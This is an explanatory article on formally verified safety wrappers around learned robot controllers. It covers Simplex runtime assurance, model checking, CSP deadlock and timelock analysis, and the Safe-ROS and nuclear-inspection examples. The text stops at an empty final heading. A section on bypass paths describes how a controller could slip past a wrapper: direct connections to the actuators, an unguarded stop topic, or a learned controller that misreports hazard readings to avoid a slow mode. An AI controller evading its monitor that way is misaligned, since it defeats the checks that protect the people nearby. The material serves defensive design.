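# Formally verified safety wrappers for learned controllers: deadlock freedom and deadlines on mode changes

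## What is a safety wrapper, and why put one around a learned controller?

A safety wrapper is a small program that sits between an AI component and the machine the component commands. It forwards, alters or blocks each command. The component is usually a learned controller, meaning that its behaviour comes from training rather than from hand-written rules. A learned controller may choose the speed of a warehouse robot or the steering angle of a car. The wrapper consists of explicit rules, and its designers keep it small because they want to prove, before the machine moves, that the wrapper obeys certain limits in every situation it can reach.

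Engineers call such a proof formal verification. Unlike testing, it covers all cases, including those nobody thought to try. In *Safe AI for CPS* (2018), Fulton and Platzer judged it infeasible to establish the safety of a self-driving car by testing, because the software has become too complex. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, machines in which software controls a physical process.) Researchers have tried to verify learned controllers directly, which would remove the need for a wrapper, but their results show that this is far from working for large models.

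### Why the network itself is hard to verify

Most learned controllers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes on a number. In the most common design, it passes on the sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. A proof about all inputs has to account for both cases at every neuron, and 300 neurons allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Current tools avoid listing these combinations by taking a whole range of inputs at once and computing an outer bound on everything the network could output. If the bound does not overlap the forbidden outputs, the property holds for that range. If it does, the tool splits the range, or the two cases of one neuron, and tries again on each part. On hard problems, the number of parts grows until the tool runs out of time.

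ACAS Xu, a real example, is a family of 45 neural networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to prevent collisions. Each network has 300 neurons and only five inputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, recall that the original attempts to verify ten properties of these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The tools have improved much since then, and the competition now allows 116 seconds for each of those problems. In the 2026 round, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by finding a counterexample. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

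The networks and questions are more modest than those totals suggest. The largest network, which classifies photographs, had 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported the same maximum a year earlier. The organisers posed 18 problems about this network, some of which let only a single pixel vary. Two vision transformers, which share their basic design with today's language models, had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because their proposers deliberately made them shallow and narrow. For these, the tools had to determine whether an image keeps its label when each pixel shifts by at most one brightness step out of 255. One benchmark is closer to what a moving machine needs. It requires the tool to show that a learned safety certificate holds for every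 state in a bounded region, and its networks, which have the dynamics of the controlled system built in, have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

How hard a network is to verify depends on its training as well as its size. For one set of image classifiers trained specifically for provable robustness, widening the network raised the share of verification problems still undecided after 1,000 seconds from 6.6% to 14.3%. With a different training target, the same widening made no difference. Ladner and colleagues still call the verification of neural networks an "open problem".

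It is also hard to specify what to prove about a learned controller, because nobody can write down the correct output of a camera-driven network for every possible picture. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) note that safety requirements concern objects, distances and changes over time, whereas a network's inputs are pixels. Proving a property of the network therefore gives practical assurance only once somebody has connected that property to the requirements of the whole machine. They recommend using formal proof for the components whose correctness people can specify and check independently.

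A wrapper is such a component. Its rules refer to a few quantities, such as a distance and a speed limit, and its developers know what it ought to do because they wrote it for that purpose. Fulton and Platzer note that verification benefits from simplicity, while people value AI for its flexibility in situations that nobody predicted. Separating the two programs keeps the wrapper simple enough to verify and the learned controller flexible.

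### From the safety bag to runtime assurance

The separation is older than modern machine learning. In the 1980s, railway engineers worked on a version of it for interlockings, the equipment that keeps signals and points from setting conflicting routes. Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987) specified a separate safety module for ELEKTRA, an electronic interlocking from ITT-Austria, with a prototype of about 100 to 200 safety rules. It seems odd today that the AI was in the safety module, which ran on a production system, rule-matching software that counted as artificial intelligence at the time.

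IEC (2000), part 7 of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for safety-related electronics, lists this arrangement as a technique called the "safety bag". An external monitor, on an independent computer and built to a different specification, has the sole task of ensuring that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". The monitor may therefore allow an action that is wrong but harmless. Checking only for harm requires much less capability than checking for correctness, which would take a monitor about as capable as the main computer.

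When the main computer is heading for a hazardous state, the standard requires one of the two computers to bring the system back to a safe state. For a train, the obvious safe state is stopped, but an aircraft in flight has no such obvious state because something must keep flying it.

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". In Simplex, a monitor switches control from a capable but untrusted controller to a verified fallback controller. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

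Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting routine but want to use a fast one they cannot verify. They let the fast routine rearrange the list but prevent it from adding, deleting or modifying items. When it finishes, a short check goes through the list once to see whether the items are in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, the slow routine sorts the list. The result is correct whatever the fast routine does, and Sha remarks that the argument would also hold if a human replaced the fast routine.

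Control is harder to check than sorting, because there is often no way to tell whether a command to a moving machine is the correct one. The Simplex monitor instead checks whether the command would leave the machine within the region from which the fallback controller can keep it stable, and rejects the command if it would not. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that have been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary one can handle.

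Runtime assurance is the wider practice of keeping a system safe by monitoring it and stepping in while it runs, instead of proving the untrusted part correct beforehand. In aviation, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) study how to combine untrusted and trusted elements so that the overall system counts as safe. More recently, the untrusted part may be a program that learns, so its behavior may change over time. For this case, Fulton and Platzer first prove a simple controller safe in a mathematical model of the machine, then derive from the proof a formula that a monitor can evaluate at each step. In their example of a car approaching an obstacle, the learning program may accelerate only when the formula holds, which means the car will still be able to brake in time afterwards. Within those limits, the program's learning is unrestricted. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations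 of Cyber-Physical Systems*, calls this wrapping the learner in a verified safety sandbox.

The basic design has changed little since 2001. Zheng and colleagues' approach to assuring machines that contain large language and vision models still uses a Simplex architecture for the layer that acts during operation, with a learned controller, a monitor and a verified safe controller to fall back on.

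### What a proof about a wrapper looks like

A speed limiter with two modes is enough to show what engineers prove and how. A mode is a named operating state of the wrapper with its own limits on commands. In Normal mode, the limiter lets the learned controller drive fast or slow. Caution mode begins when a sensor reports that a person is near and ends when the sensor reports that the way is clear. In Caution mode, the limiter responds to every request with a slow command.

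The limiter is a state machine. It is always in one of a fixed set of states, and each event either moves it to another state or is impossible in the current one. Its state consists of the mode and the unanswered request, if any, which gives six states in total.

| Mode | Request waiting | Events that can come next |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | ask fast, ask slow, near |
| Normal | fast | drive fast, near |
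| Normal | slow | drive slow, near |
| Caution | none | ask fast, ask slow, clear |
| Caution | fast | drive slow, clear |
| Caution | slow | drive slow, clear |

A trace is one possible sequence of visible events, for example *ask fast, drive fast, near, ask fast, drive slow*. Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of such a model for a violation of a stated property. One such property is that *drive fast* never occurs between *near* and the next *clear*. The search covers six states and fourteen transitions and finds no violation, so the property holds for traces of every length.

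Now suppose the limiter set the speed when a request arrives instead of when it sends the command. The model checker would return the trace *ask fast, near, drive fast*, in which the controller requests full speed while nobody is nearby, a person then appears, and the machine still sets off at full speed. Testers could run this program for weeks without a person appearing in the brief gap between request and command, but the model checker's exhaustive search cannot miss this case.

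Engineers often write the requirement as a second, looser state machine, a specification that permits everything except the forbidden behaviour. The wrapper refines the specification when everything the wrapper can do is permitted by it. If behaviour means traces, the condition is simply

traces(wrapper) ⊆ traces(specification).

A wrapper that never does anything satisfies refinement in this sense, because its only trace is the empty trace, which breaks no prohibition. Ensuring that the machine also works requires additional conditions.

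Real wrappers have many more than six states, and each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number. The method still works on designs of practical interest, including the wrapper for a robot for inspecting nuclear facilities.

### Never, eventually, and in time

The limiter's prohibition on driving fast is a safety property, which in computer science means a requirement that something bad never happens. This sense of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one because it concerns events in a program, not whether anyone gets hurt. A finite trace is enough to show a violation, as the three-event trace above did.

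A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every request eventually receives a drive command. A wrapper that takes requests and never answers them violates this property. The limiter in the table can violate it too, because after *ask fast* the sensor could report *near, clear, near, clear* for ever without a command following. No finite trace proves the failure, since a command might still come next, so the counterexample is an endless run. The designer can either change the rules so that a waiting request is answered first, or explicitly assume that the sensor will not flicker for ever.

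"Liveness" also has a weaker meaning. Platzer writes safety as P → [α]Q, which means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every run of the system α. His formula for liveness, P → ⟨α⟩Q, requires only that some run of α ends with Q true, so proving it for the limiter would show that the limiter can answer a request, but not that it will.

Even a full guarantee that the robot eventually slows down does little to protect a person in its path, since a robot that slows down an hour later satisfies it. Protecting that person requires a deadline, such as the limiter sending a slow command within 0.2 seconds of *near*. A finite trace can again expose a violation, provided that the events are timestamped. The table has no clock, so the deadline is neither true nor false of that model, and the designer would have to add time to the model before checking it. The three kinds of property are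 separate proof obligations, and a wrapper may meet one and fail another.

### The bargain

The table doesn't describe how the learned controller decides. Wherever a request is possible, the model allows both *ask fast* and *ask slow*, and the model checker explores both. The proof therefore holds whether the controller is well trained, badly trained or taken over by an attacker, as long as it can affect the machine only through those requests. Developers can also retrain it without repeating the proof. Fulton and Platzer insist that a proof also cover every possible behavior of the physical world, because a disturbance that occurs only 5% of the time will still occur at some point in a long drive.

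A safety wrapper's proof covers the wrapper, and the AI inside may do anything. The proof doesn't ensure good performance, since the wrapper will let through foolish commands as long as they are permitted. The guarantee also has conditions. Sha requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs on time, and that it still works under all the faults the designers have assumed. The limiter also relies on a sensor that detects people and on a slow speed that is slow enough to be safe. In Fulton and Platzer's method, the guarantee holds for any learned policy as long as the equations for the machine's motion are accurate. When the monitor finds that the motion no longer fits the equations, the basic version of their algorithm lets the learner take any action, because the proof no longer identifies a safe one.

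## How does a wrapper intercept a command and change it?

To overrule a controller, a wrapper needs a point in the robot's software that every command passes through, and something else to send to the motors when it rejects a command. Two projects published in November 2025 show how this can be done. They share an author, Louise Dennis of the University of Manchester, and both use the Scout Mini, a small four-wheeled robot made by AgileX, as their example. One is a detailed formal model of a wrapper with three modes, and the other is a simpler wrapper that runs on the robot.

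### Three modes for a nuclear inspection robot

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that patrols a nuclear storage facility. The robot visits four waypoints in a fixed order, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. It must avoid known radiation hot spots and end the mission early if its battery runs low.

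The case is illustrative, and the results concern models of the software rather than a robot driven through such a facility. The modelled navigator has no learned component. It steps through a hand-written list of waypoints, and Abeywickrama and colleagues leave learning-enabled components to future work. The example is still relevant to learned controllers because the model checker examines the wrapper's state machine separately from the navigator, regardless of what produces the requests.

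The software has three controllers. The navigator issues requests, the safety wrapper checks them, and the ground pilot drives the robot's actuators to execute what the wrapper approves. The researchers drew all three as state machines in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots. A tool then translated the drawings into CSP, a mathematical notation for programs that interact through shared events. Requests enter the wrapper as the events *reqVelocity* and *reqDirection*, and commands leave it as *cmdVelocity* and *cmdDirection*.

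The wrapper compares each radiation reading with two thresholds, R1 and R2, and has a mode for each of the three possible results.

| Mode | Trigger | Speed | Operator and navigator inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | start of mission | 2 (full) | accepted, but the wrapper blocks entry into unsafe zones |
| Caution | dose above R1 | 1 (slow) | ignored |
| Emergency Retrieval | dose above R2 | 0 (halt) | ignored |

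In every mode, the mission ends in a state called Abort if the battery level is below a set threshold. The speeds and thresholds are abstract levels. A second model, written for PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities, sets R1 to 1 and R2 to 2. Anyone building the robot would have to choose actual dose rates.

Suppose the robot is in Patrol, driving at speed 2 towards its third waypoint, when the radiation rises.

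1. The sensor reports a dose rate above R1 but below R2.
2. A small state machine called the radiation monitor classifies the reading as Amber and reports this to the wrapper. (It would classify a safe reading as Green and a reading above R2 as Red.)
3. The wrapper switches from Patrol to Caution, raises an alert and sends the speed command 1.
4. The ground pilot slows the robot.
5. An operator asks for a new heading. The wrapper sends nothing on to the ground pilot.

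The robot then continues to its third waypoint at the lower speed. This is consistent with the rule that the wrapper ignores the navigator in Caution, because in the PRISM model the wrapper blocks new requests for a heading or a velocity, but the robot can still move to the next waypoint on its list. A leg at slow speed uses 10 points of battery charge out of 100, compared with 20 at full speed.

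If the next reading is above R2, the radiation monitor reports Red. The wrapper switches to Emergency Retrieval and sends the speed command 0, and the ground pilot halts the robot where it is. The robot remains exposed to the radiation while it waits for someone to retrieve it. A Red reading in Patrol has the same effect, without the wrapper entering Caution first.

Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote the requirements as a list of assertions for the model checker.

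| Assertion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A1–A2 | The wrapper is deterministic (the same events always leave it with the same possible responses) and never deadlocks. |
| A3 | The robot visits the waypoints in strict sequence. |
| A4 | Each radiation reading leads to the correct mode and speed. |
| A5 | The speed changes immediately when the system detects a hazard. |
| A6 | Operator and navigator inputs have no effect in Caution or Emergency Retrieval. |
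| A7 | Once in Emergency Retrieval, the system stays there until the mission ends. |
| A8 | If the battery falls below the threshold, the system goes immediately to Abort. |

The formal version of A4 is a specification that the wrapper must refine. After a Green reading, the next event must be the speed command 2; after Amber, it must be 1; and after Red, it must be 0. Requests and direction commands may occur at other times, but speed commands may not. A wrapper that refines this specification therefore always sets the speed from the readings and never forwards a requested speed, even in Patrol.

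A4 requires full speed after a Green reading regardless of earlier readings, so a robot in Caution speeds up again when it gets a Green reading. In the PRISM model, the robot instead stays slow for the rest of the mission because there is no transition from Caution back to Patrol. A4 would also require full speed if a Green reading arrived in Emergency Retrieval, where A7 requires the system to stay. To satisfy both assertions and keep the robot halted without deadlocking, the wrapper must stop accepting Green readings in that mode.

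### Safe-ROS: a wrapper on a real robot

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a wrapper for a Scout Mini robot that runs on the Robot Operating System (ROS). ROS is widely used software that lets the programs controlling a robot exchange messages. These programs, called nodes, publish messages on named channels called topics, and each node receives the messages published on the topics it subscribes to.

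In the robot's ordinary control software, several nodes use laser scans to estimate the robot's position on a map. A planner then computes a path and publishes velocity commands on a topic called */cmd_vel*. The architecture is meant to accommodate neural networks, but this prototype uses a standard navigation package. According to Benjumea and colleagues, the package's probabilistic methods occasionally produce unsafe motions, for example when the sensor is noisy or the position estimate is wrong.

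The interceptor node is a short Python program that sits between the planner and the actuators. It subscribes to the planner's velocity commands and to a second topic that carries stop requests. Normally it forwards each velocity command unchanged. After a stop request, it discards the planner's commands and publishes a velocity of zero instead. When the stop requests end, it resumes forwarding.

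A separate rule-based agent decides when the robot should stop. It is written in Gwendolen, a language in which programmers describe decisions in terms of beliefs and plans so that a model checker can examine them. The safety requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres. Java code around the agent finds the smallest distance in each laser scan and gives the agent the belief *too_close* if that distance is below the limit. The agent's only plan is to request a stop when it acquires this belief. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that a hardware cut-off could also stop the robot, but they chose an agent because they want to add behaviour that simple hardware cannot provide, such as returning to a door.

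Because one program decides and another enforces, there are two things to prove. For the agent, a model checker showed that whenever it believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped, with no limit on how long that takes. For the interceptor, the researchers rewrote its logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A Dafny programmer attaches a contract to each piece of code, and the verifier tries to prove that the code fulfils it for every possible input. The contract for handling a velocity command *msg* has two clauses:

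stop requested ⇒ output = (0, 0, 0)

no stop requested ⇒ output = *msg*

The second clause rules out a wrapper that satisfies the first by never letting the robot move. Dafny automatically verified three proof obligations, one for each part of the program: the interceptor starts with no stop requested, a message on the stop topic sets the stop flag to that message's value, and the handling of velocity commands fulfils the contract above.

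The proof covers a Dafny model of the interceptor, not the Python program itself. In the model, the interceptor produces an output only when a velocity command arrives. If the planner sent "forward" and then crashed, a stop request would set the flag, but the contract would not require a zero command to follow. The model also keeps the flag set until a message clears it, whereas the running system is described as resuming forwarding once stop requests cease.

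The team tested the system in a simulated nuclear storage room, then in a laboratory. On each mission, the robot was to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. In simulation, the agent stopped the robot so often that the researchers had to adjust the planner to keep it from choosing paths through unsafe areas, and the agent still intervened several times after that. In the laboratory, they placed cones and barrels in the robot's way, shifted some from their mapped positions and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold. Benjumea and colleagues do not report the number of runs or how far from the obstacles the robot stopped, so the tests show that the parts work together but give little evidence of how reliably. The wrapper and the planner also share a computer and a laser scanner in this prototype,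 whereas the finished architecture is supposed to give them separate ones.

### Four ways to intervene

Safe-ROS replaces a rejected command with zero, while the nuclear wrapper ignores requests and sets its own speed. A wrapper can also block a command, clip it to a limit, replace it with the nearest safe command or hand control to a fallback controller. These options differ in how much information about the machine the wrapper needs and how much of the controller's plan it preserves.

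Blocking a command requires the least knowledge, since the wrapper only has to recognise that it is forbidden. But a machine that receives no new command may continue with the old one, so withholding "turn left" from a moving robot may not stop it. Safe-ROS avoids this by sending an explicit zero.

Long-running tasks complicate blocking further. In ROS 2, the successor to the version that Safe-ROS uses, a program starts such a task by sending a goal, such as "drive to this position", and waits for another program to accept or reject it. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) describes a tool that reroutes these messages through a monitor, which uses a separate program to check whether each one complies with the rules. The monitor answers a forbidden goal with a rejection, because the sender would keep waiting for a reply if the goal were just discarded. Once the other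 program has accepted a goal, the monitor has to send a cancellation to stop the task. Blocking the progress reports would only hide them from the sender while the task continued.

They tested this on a simulated vehicle with a robot arm, using the rule that the gripper must not open while the vehicle is driving. The robot picked up a box, and two metres into a five-metre trip, a script sent a command to open the gripper. The robot dropped the box when it ran without the monitor, but with the monitor the gripper stayed closed and the robot continued towards its destination. Neither the navigation software nor the arm's software needed any changes, and neither could have enforced the rule alone, because each had information only about its own half of the robot.

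Checking messages takes time, and a wrapper that has to meet a deadline must allow for the delay. Paltrinieri and Ferrando measured about 5 to 8 milliseconds of added time per task in a benchmark with one sender and one receiver. Across all their configurations, the median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor as without. The tasks in that benchmark were very short calculations, so the ratio would be much smaller for a robot that drives for a minute.

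Clipping keeps the command but limits its size. The Collision Monitor in Nav2, the navigation software for ROS 2, does something similar using zones around the robot. In the example in *Using Collision Monitor*, the robot slows to 30% of the commanded speed when four or more sensor points fall in an outer box, and stops when four or more fall in an inner box. *Collision Monitor* also describes an "approach" mode, which slows the robot just enough to keep it a set number of seconds from a collision. According to the documentation, the monitor runs on an ordinary processor and does not provide hard real-time safety certification.

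Clipping can change a machine's path as well as its speed. Suppose a controller commands a robot to drive at 1 metre per second while turning at 0.5 radians per second. The robot would follow a circle with a radius of 1 / 0.5 = 2 metres. If the wrapper clips only the speed, to 0.5 metres per second, the radius shrinks to 1 metre, and the robot may hit an obstacle that the original path would have avoided. Halving both the speed and the turning rate keeps the robot on the original path at half the speed.

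When limits on several quantities interact, clipping them one at a time may not produce a safe command. The wrapper can instead look for the safe command closest to the one requested:

*a*ₛₐfₑ = the *a′* in the safe set that minimises ‖*a′* − *a*‖.

Projection changes each unsafe command to the closest safe one by solving a constrained optimisation problem. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, distinguishes projection from replacement, which substitutes any safe action for an unsafe one, and from masking, which lets the controller choose only among safe actions.

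Projection has a drawback if the controller keeps learning inside the wrapper. With a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second, projection changes requests for 0.6 and 5 metres per second to the same 0.5. The machine then behaves identically, so the controller gets the same reward and no indication that one request was far worse. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this effect action aliasing.

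Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, raise another objection, which applies to robot arms even after training. Projection puts every corrected movement on the edge of the safe region, so the arm has to work close to collisions, where its controller often does badly. Their wrapper adapts masking to finished controllers by keeping the direction of the movement and shortening it:

*a*ₛₐfₑ = (*d*ₛₐfₑ / *d*ₘₐₓ) · *a*.

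Here *d*ₛₐfₑ is the distance to the edge of the safe region in the requested direction, and *d*ₘₐₓ is the largest step the arm may take in that direction. If the safe region extends beyond the largest step, the command goes through unchanged. With a largest step of 10 units and an edge 4 units away, a request for 10 becomes 4. A request for 3, which was already safe, becomes 1.2. The arm therefore slows down as it approaches an obstacle, but the wrapper also alters many safe commands. In a simulated task with a can in a cluttered bin, the wrapper intervened in 54% of time steps.

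Handing over to a fallback controller requires the most preparation, because the wrapper has to act while the fallback can still cope. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the condition as

*F*(*s*, *a*) ⊆ Dom(*C*ₜ₊₁),

where *F*(*s*, *a*) is the set of all states that could follow if the machine takes action *a* in state *s*, and Dom(*C*ₜ₊₁) is the set of states in which the fallback controller has a safe action at the next step. The wrapper accepts a command only if every possible outcome lies in that set. This is the rule of the Simplex architecture in set notation, with the uncertainty about the outcome made explicit.

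The choice of fallback controller greatly affects how well the machine performs. When Beaudin and colleagues' wrapper cannot establish a safe region in time, its fallback controller moves the arm towards the centre of the best region found so far, and so away from obstacles. The wrapper used this fallback in only 4% of time steps in the can task, but when the researchers replaced it with one that stops the arm, the success rate fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck near obstacles.

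A wheeled robot can stand still with its motors at zero, but a humanoid needs active control to keep its balance even when stopped. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a system in which a light curtain or emergency button triggers a balanced standing halt. Safety software on the robot receives the stop signal and commands the walking controller to carry out the halt. The stop therefore depends on the controller it is supposed to overrule, a dependence that a Simplex design would avoid.

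### Every path to the actuators

All four interventions depend on the machine acting only on what the wrapper sends. The same requirement in computer security is called complete mediation, which means that a program controlling access to files must check every access.

Suppose the nuclear robot's wrapper satisfies A4, so that it answers every Amber reading with speed 1. This guarantees that the robot slows down only if every speed reaching the ground pilot comes from the wrapper. If the navigator also has a direct connection to the ground pilot, perhaps left over from an early test, the sequence *Amber reading, wrapper sends 1, navigator sends 2* becomes possible, and the robot drives through the radiation at full speed. Every assertion about the wrapper's own events, including A4, remains true in this case.

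If a model of the whole robot includes the direct connection, a model checker that examines the speeds reaching the ground pilot will find this sequence. If the robot has the connection but the model omits it, the checker will still report success. It is also hard to limit the damage by arguing that the controller will rarely use the connection, since the proof assumes nothing about the controller and so does not estimate how often an unfiltered command would be dangerous.

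A formal model can also let the controller bypass the wrapper. In the PRISM model of the nuclear robot, the navigator reads the wrapper's current mode and follows a separate movement rule for each mode, including a rule to stay put in Emergency Retrieval. This simplification is reasonable for a hand-written navigator. If a learned controller replaced it, however, the model would assume that the controller follows these rules, when the wrapper is supposed to enforce them.

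The wrapper's inputs need protection too. The Dafny contract for Safe-ROS sets the stop flag to whatever value arrives on the stop topic, so any program that published "false" there could cancel a stop without sending a velocity command. In the nuclear model, the radiation monitor is part of the navigator's controller. If developers replaced that controller with a learned one, the learned controller would report the hazard to its own supervisor and could avoid Caution by classifying every reading as Green. Developers would first have to move the radiation monitor out of the navigator.

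On a real robot, a single line in a configuration file can cause a bypass. According to Nav2's tutorial, the Collision Monitor "must be the last link" in the chain that processes velocity commands. But in the start-up file that the tutorial modifies, the node that smooths the commands publishes directly to the topic that drives the motors. The user has to delete the setting that sends its output there, so that the output goes to the Collision Monitor instead. If the user starts the monitor but forgets this edit, the robot will drive normally and the monitor will receive no commands to check.

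Access rules can prevent this kind of mistake. The ROS 2 design documents describe a policy under which a node may use a topic only if a rule explicitly allows it. The example policy in the ROS tutorial *Setting access controls* restricts a node to publishing on one named topic, and developers must re-sign the permissions file after every change. If developers gave only the wrapper permission to publish on the motor topic, a misdirected planner would not move the robot, and they would notice the error at once.

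Some bypasses are deliberate. In a robotics forum question, *nav2 collision monitor how to recover after stop*, Michael wrote that after the Collision Monitor had stopped his robot, the only way he had found to get it moving was to send velocity commands directly to the robot. He pointed out that it should be able to back away from an obstacle ahead, since not every obstacle moves away. Someone replied that he should design the zones carefully and mentioned that Nav2 can apply different zones depending on the commanded velocity. With a separate zone for reversing, the robot can back away from an obstacle in front without anyone bypassing the monitor.

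## What does it mean to prove a wrapper free of deadlock?

The first two assertions about the nuclear robot's wrapper, A1 and A2, require it to be deterministic and never to deadlock. A deadlock is a state of a model in which no further event can happen. If the wrapper deadlocks while the robot is driving, the ground pilot receives no new speed, including the 0 that should follow a Red reading, and the robot may continue at the last speed it received.

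### Refusing every event

CSP, the notation behind the robot's formal model, describes each program as a process that takes part in events. If two processes share an event, it happens only when both are ready for it.

Traces alone cannot reveal a deadlock. Compare two wrappers that handle requests. One answers every *request* with a *command*. The other usually does the same, but it may also stop for good after a request. Both have exactly the same traces, because any sequence that ends where the second wrapper stops is also the start of a longer sequence that both can perform. To tell them apart, CSP also records what a process can refuse. A failure is a pair (*s*, *X*), meaning that after the trace *s* the process can reach a state in which it has no internal work left and refuses every event in the set *X*. If Σ is the set of all events, a process *P* is deadlock-free when

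(*s*, Σ) ∉ failures(*P*) for every trace *s*.

The second wrapper fails this test because it can refuse every event after ⟨*request*⟩. Successful termination does not count as deadlock, because CSP marks it with its own event.

Abeywickrama and colleagues used FDR, a model checker for CSP. FDR turns the CSP text into a graph of states connected by events. It starts at the initial state, follows every possible event and records each new state until there are none left. If it finds a state with no outgoing events, it reports the trace that leads there. This trace is as short as possible because FDR explores states in order of their distance from the initial state.

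An engineer needs only one line to request the check. ProB's *Checking CSP Assertions*, part of the documentation for another CSP checker, gives the form as

assert P :[deadlock free [m]]

where *m* names the kind of comparison, such as F for failures. RoboTool, the software for drawing and checking RoboChart models, accepts something closer to English: "SafetyWrapper_SM is deadlock-free".

A small oversight can cause a deadlock. Suppose a wrapper keeps full speed when the dose is below R1 and slows down when it is above R1. At exactly R1, neither rule applies and the wrapper is stuck. *RoboChart* (Miyazawa, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) explains that RoboTool cannot detect such a gap from the drawing alone, but that FDR will find it as a deadlock. FDR can only handle finite sets of values, so RoboTool by default replaces an infinite type, such as the integers, with two or three sample values.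 If R1 is not among them, the check will pass despite the gap. Engineers can change the sample values, and they should include any thresholds the wrapper uses.

### Livelock, timelock and nondeterminism

A process livelocks when it performs internal events forever without reaching a visible one. Suppose one part of a wrapper sends another a request to confirm the current mode, and the second part responds by sending the same request back. If they repeat this endlessly, the wrapper is as useless as a deadlocked one, even though it always has a next event. Failures do not expose livelock, because they record refusals only once internal events have finished. CSP therefore also records divergences, which are the traces after which a process can livelock. The failures-divergences model combines the two records.

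A timelock is a state of a timed model in which time cannot advance. RoboTool writes timed models in tock-CSP, a dialect of CSP in which an event called *tock* marks the passing of one unit of time, so a timelock is a state that refuses *tock*. It usually means that something may miss a deadline. Miyazawa and colleagues give an example from the model of a robot that searches for dangerous gases. The model must call an operation named *randomWalk* as soon as it starts. FDR reports a timelock before any event has occurred, because nothing in the model guarantees that the robot's hardware will accept the call then. It reports another right after the call, because the operation has to finish without taking any time. Neither state is a deadlock, since the call or its completion can still happen. The timelocks disappear only if the engineers assume that the hardware always accepts the call and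 that the operation finishes instantly.

A process is nondeterministic if the same visible events can leave it with different possible responses. *Transport*, a report by RoboStar, the University of York group behind RoboChart, contains a typical case. It models one robot in a swarm that pushes objects towards a goal. After the robot sees an object at distance 0, the model may be ready only to start looking for the goal, or only to move towards the object. This is not a deadlock, because the model has a next event in both cases. RoboStar removed some of the nondeterminism and left the rest, because the robot still resumed its search on time after losing sight of the object.

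A wrapper's designers have more reason to insist on determinism. If the wrapper sometimes accepts a Red reading and sometimes refuses it after the same history, passing a test is no evidence about the next run. In CSP, a process is deterministic if it never livelocks and can never both accept and refuse the same event after the same trace. A proof of A1 therefore also rules out livelock.

The wrapper's Emergency Retrieval mode is absorbing, as A7 requires, so the wrapper cannot leave it. This does not make the mode a deadlock, which is a state in which the wrapper can do nothing. In the PRISM model, a rule for Emergency Retrieval keeps the wrapper in that mode and sets the speed to 0 again, so there is always a next step. The CSP wrapper can similarly stay active by accepting and discarding requests while the robot stands still.

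The PRISM model also has such loops for missions that have ended, whether in success, in a forbidden zone or in an abort. Modellers often add them so that a checker doesn't report a finished mission as a deadlock. They can also hide a real fault, because adding a loop to any deadlocked state removes the report. The loop is justified only if the finished program keeps running or if nothing more needs to happen.

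### Two sound parts that block each other

Consider a wrapper that takes a sensor reading, sends a command and then waits for a status report from the ground pilot. The engineer who wrote the pilot had a different order in mind: it reports its status first, to show that it is ready, and then accepts a command. In CSP, where an arrow means "and then", the two programs are

WRAPPER = *reading* → *command* → *status* → WRAPPER

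PILOT = *status* → *command* → PILOT

Each is deadlock-free on its own because it repeats its cycle forever. When connected, they must synchronise on *command* and *status*, while *reading* involves only the wrapper and the sensor.

| Moment | Wrapper is ready for | Pilot is ready for | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | *reading* | *status* | *reading* |
| After the first reading | *command* | *status* | nothing |

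The system deadlocks after a single event. The refusals show why. After ⟨*reading*⟩, the wrapper refuses *reading* and *status*, and the pilot refuses *command*. A shared event cannot happen if either side refuses it, so the two together refuse

{*reading*, *status*} ∪ {*command*} = Σ.

One repair is to reverse the pilot's order:

PILOT′ = *command* → *status* → PILOT′

Now both programs are ready for *command* after the reading and for *status* after the command, so the system repeats *reading, command, status* forever. Reversing the last two steps in the wrapper instead would also remove the deadlock, but after every reading a slow-down command would have to wait for the pilot's report.

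RoboChart also allows controllers to communicate asynchronously, so another repair is to keep both original programs and put a buffer between them that holds one status report. The pilot can then leave its report in the buffer and accept a command, which removes the deadlock. But after sending a command, the wrapper reads a report that the pilot wrote before receiving that command. Every status is one command out of date, so the wrapper could treat an old "ready" as confirmation that the robot has slowed down. FDR would pass this design because a deadlock check does not cover what the messages mean.

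### When the result carries over to the whole robot

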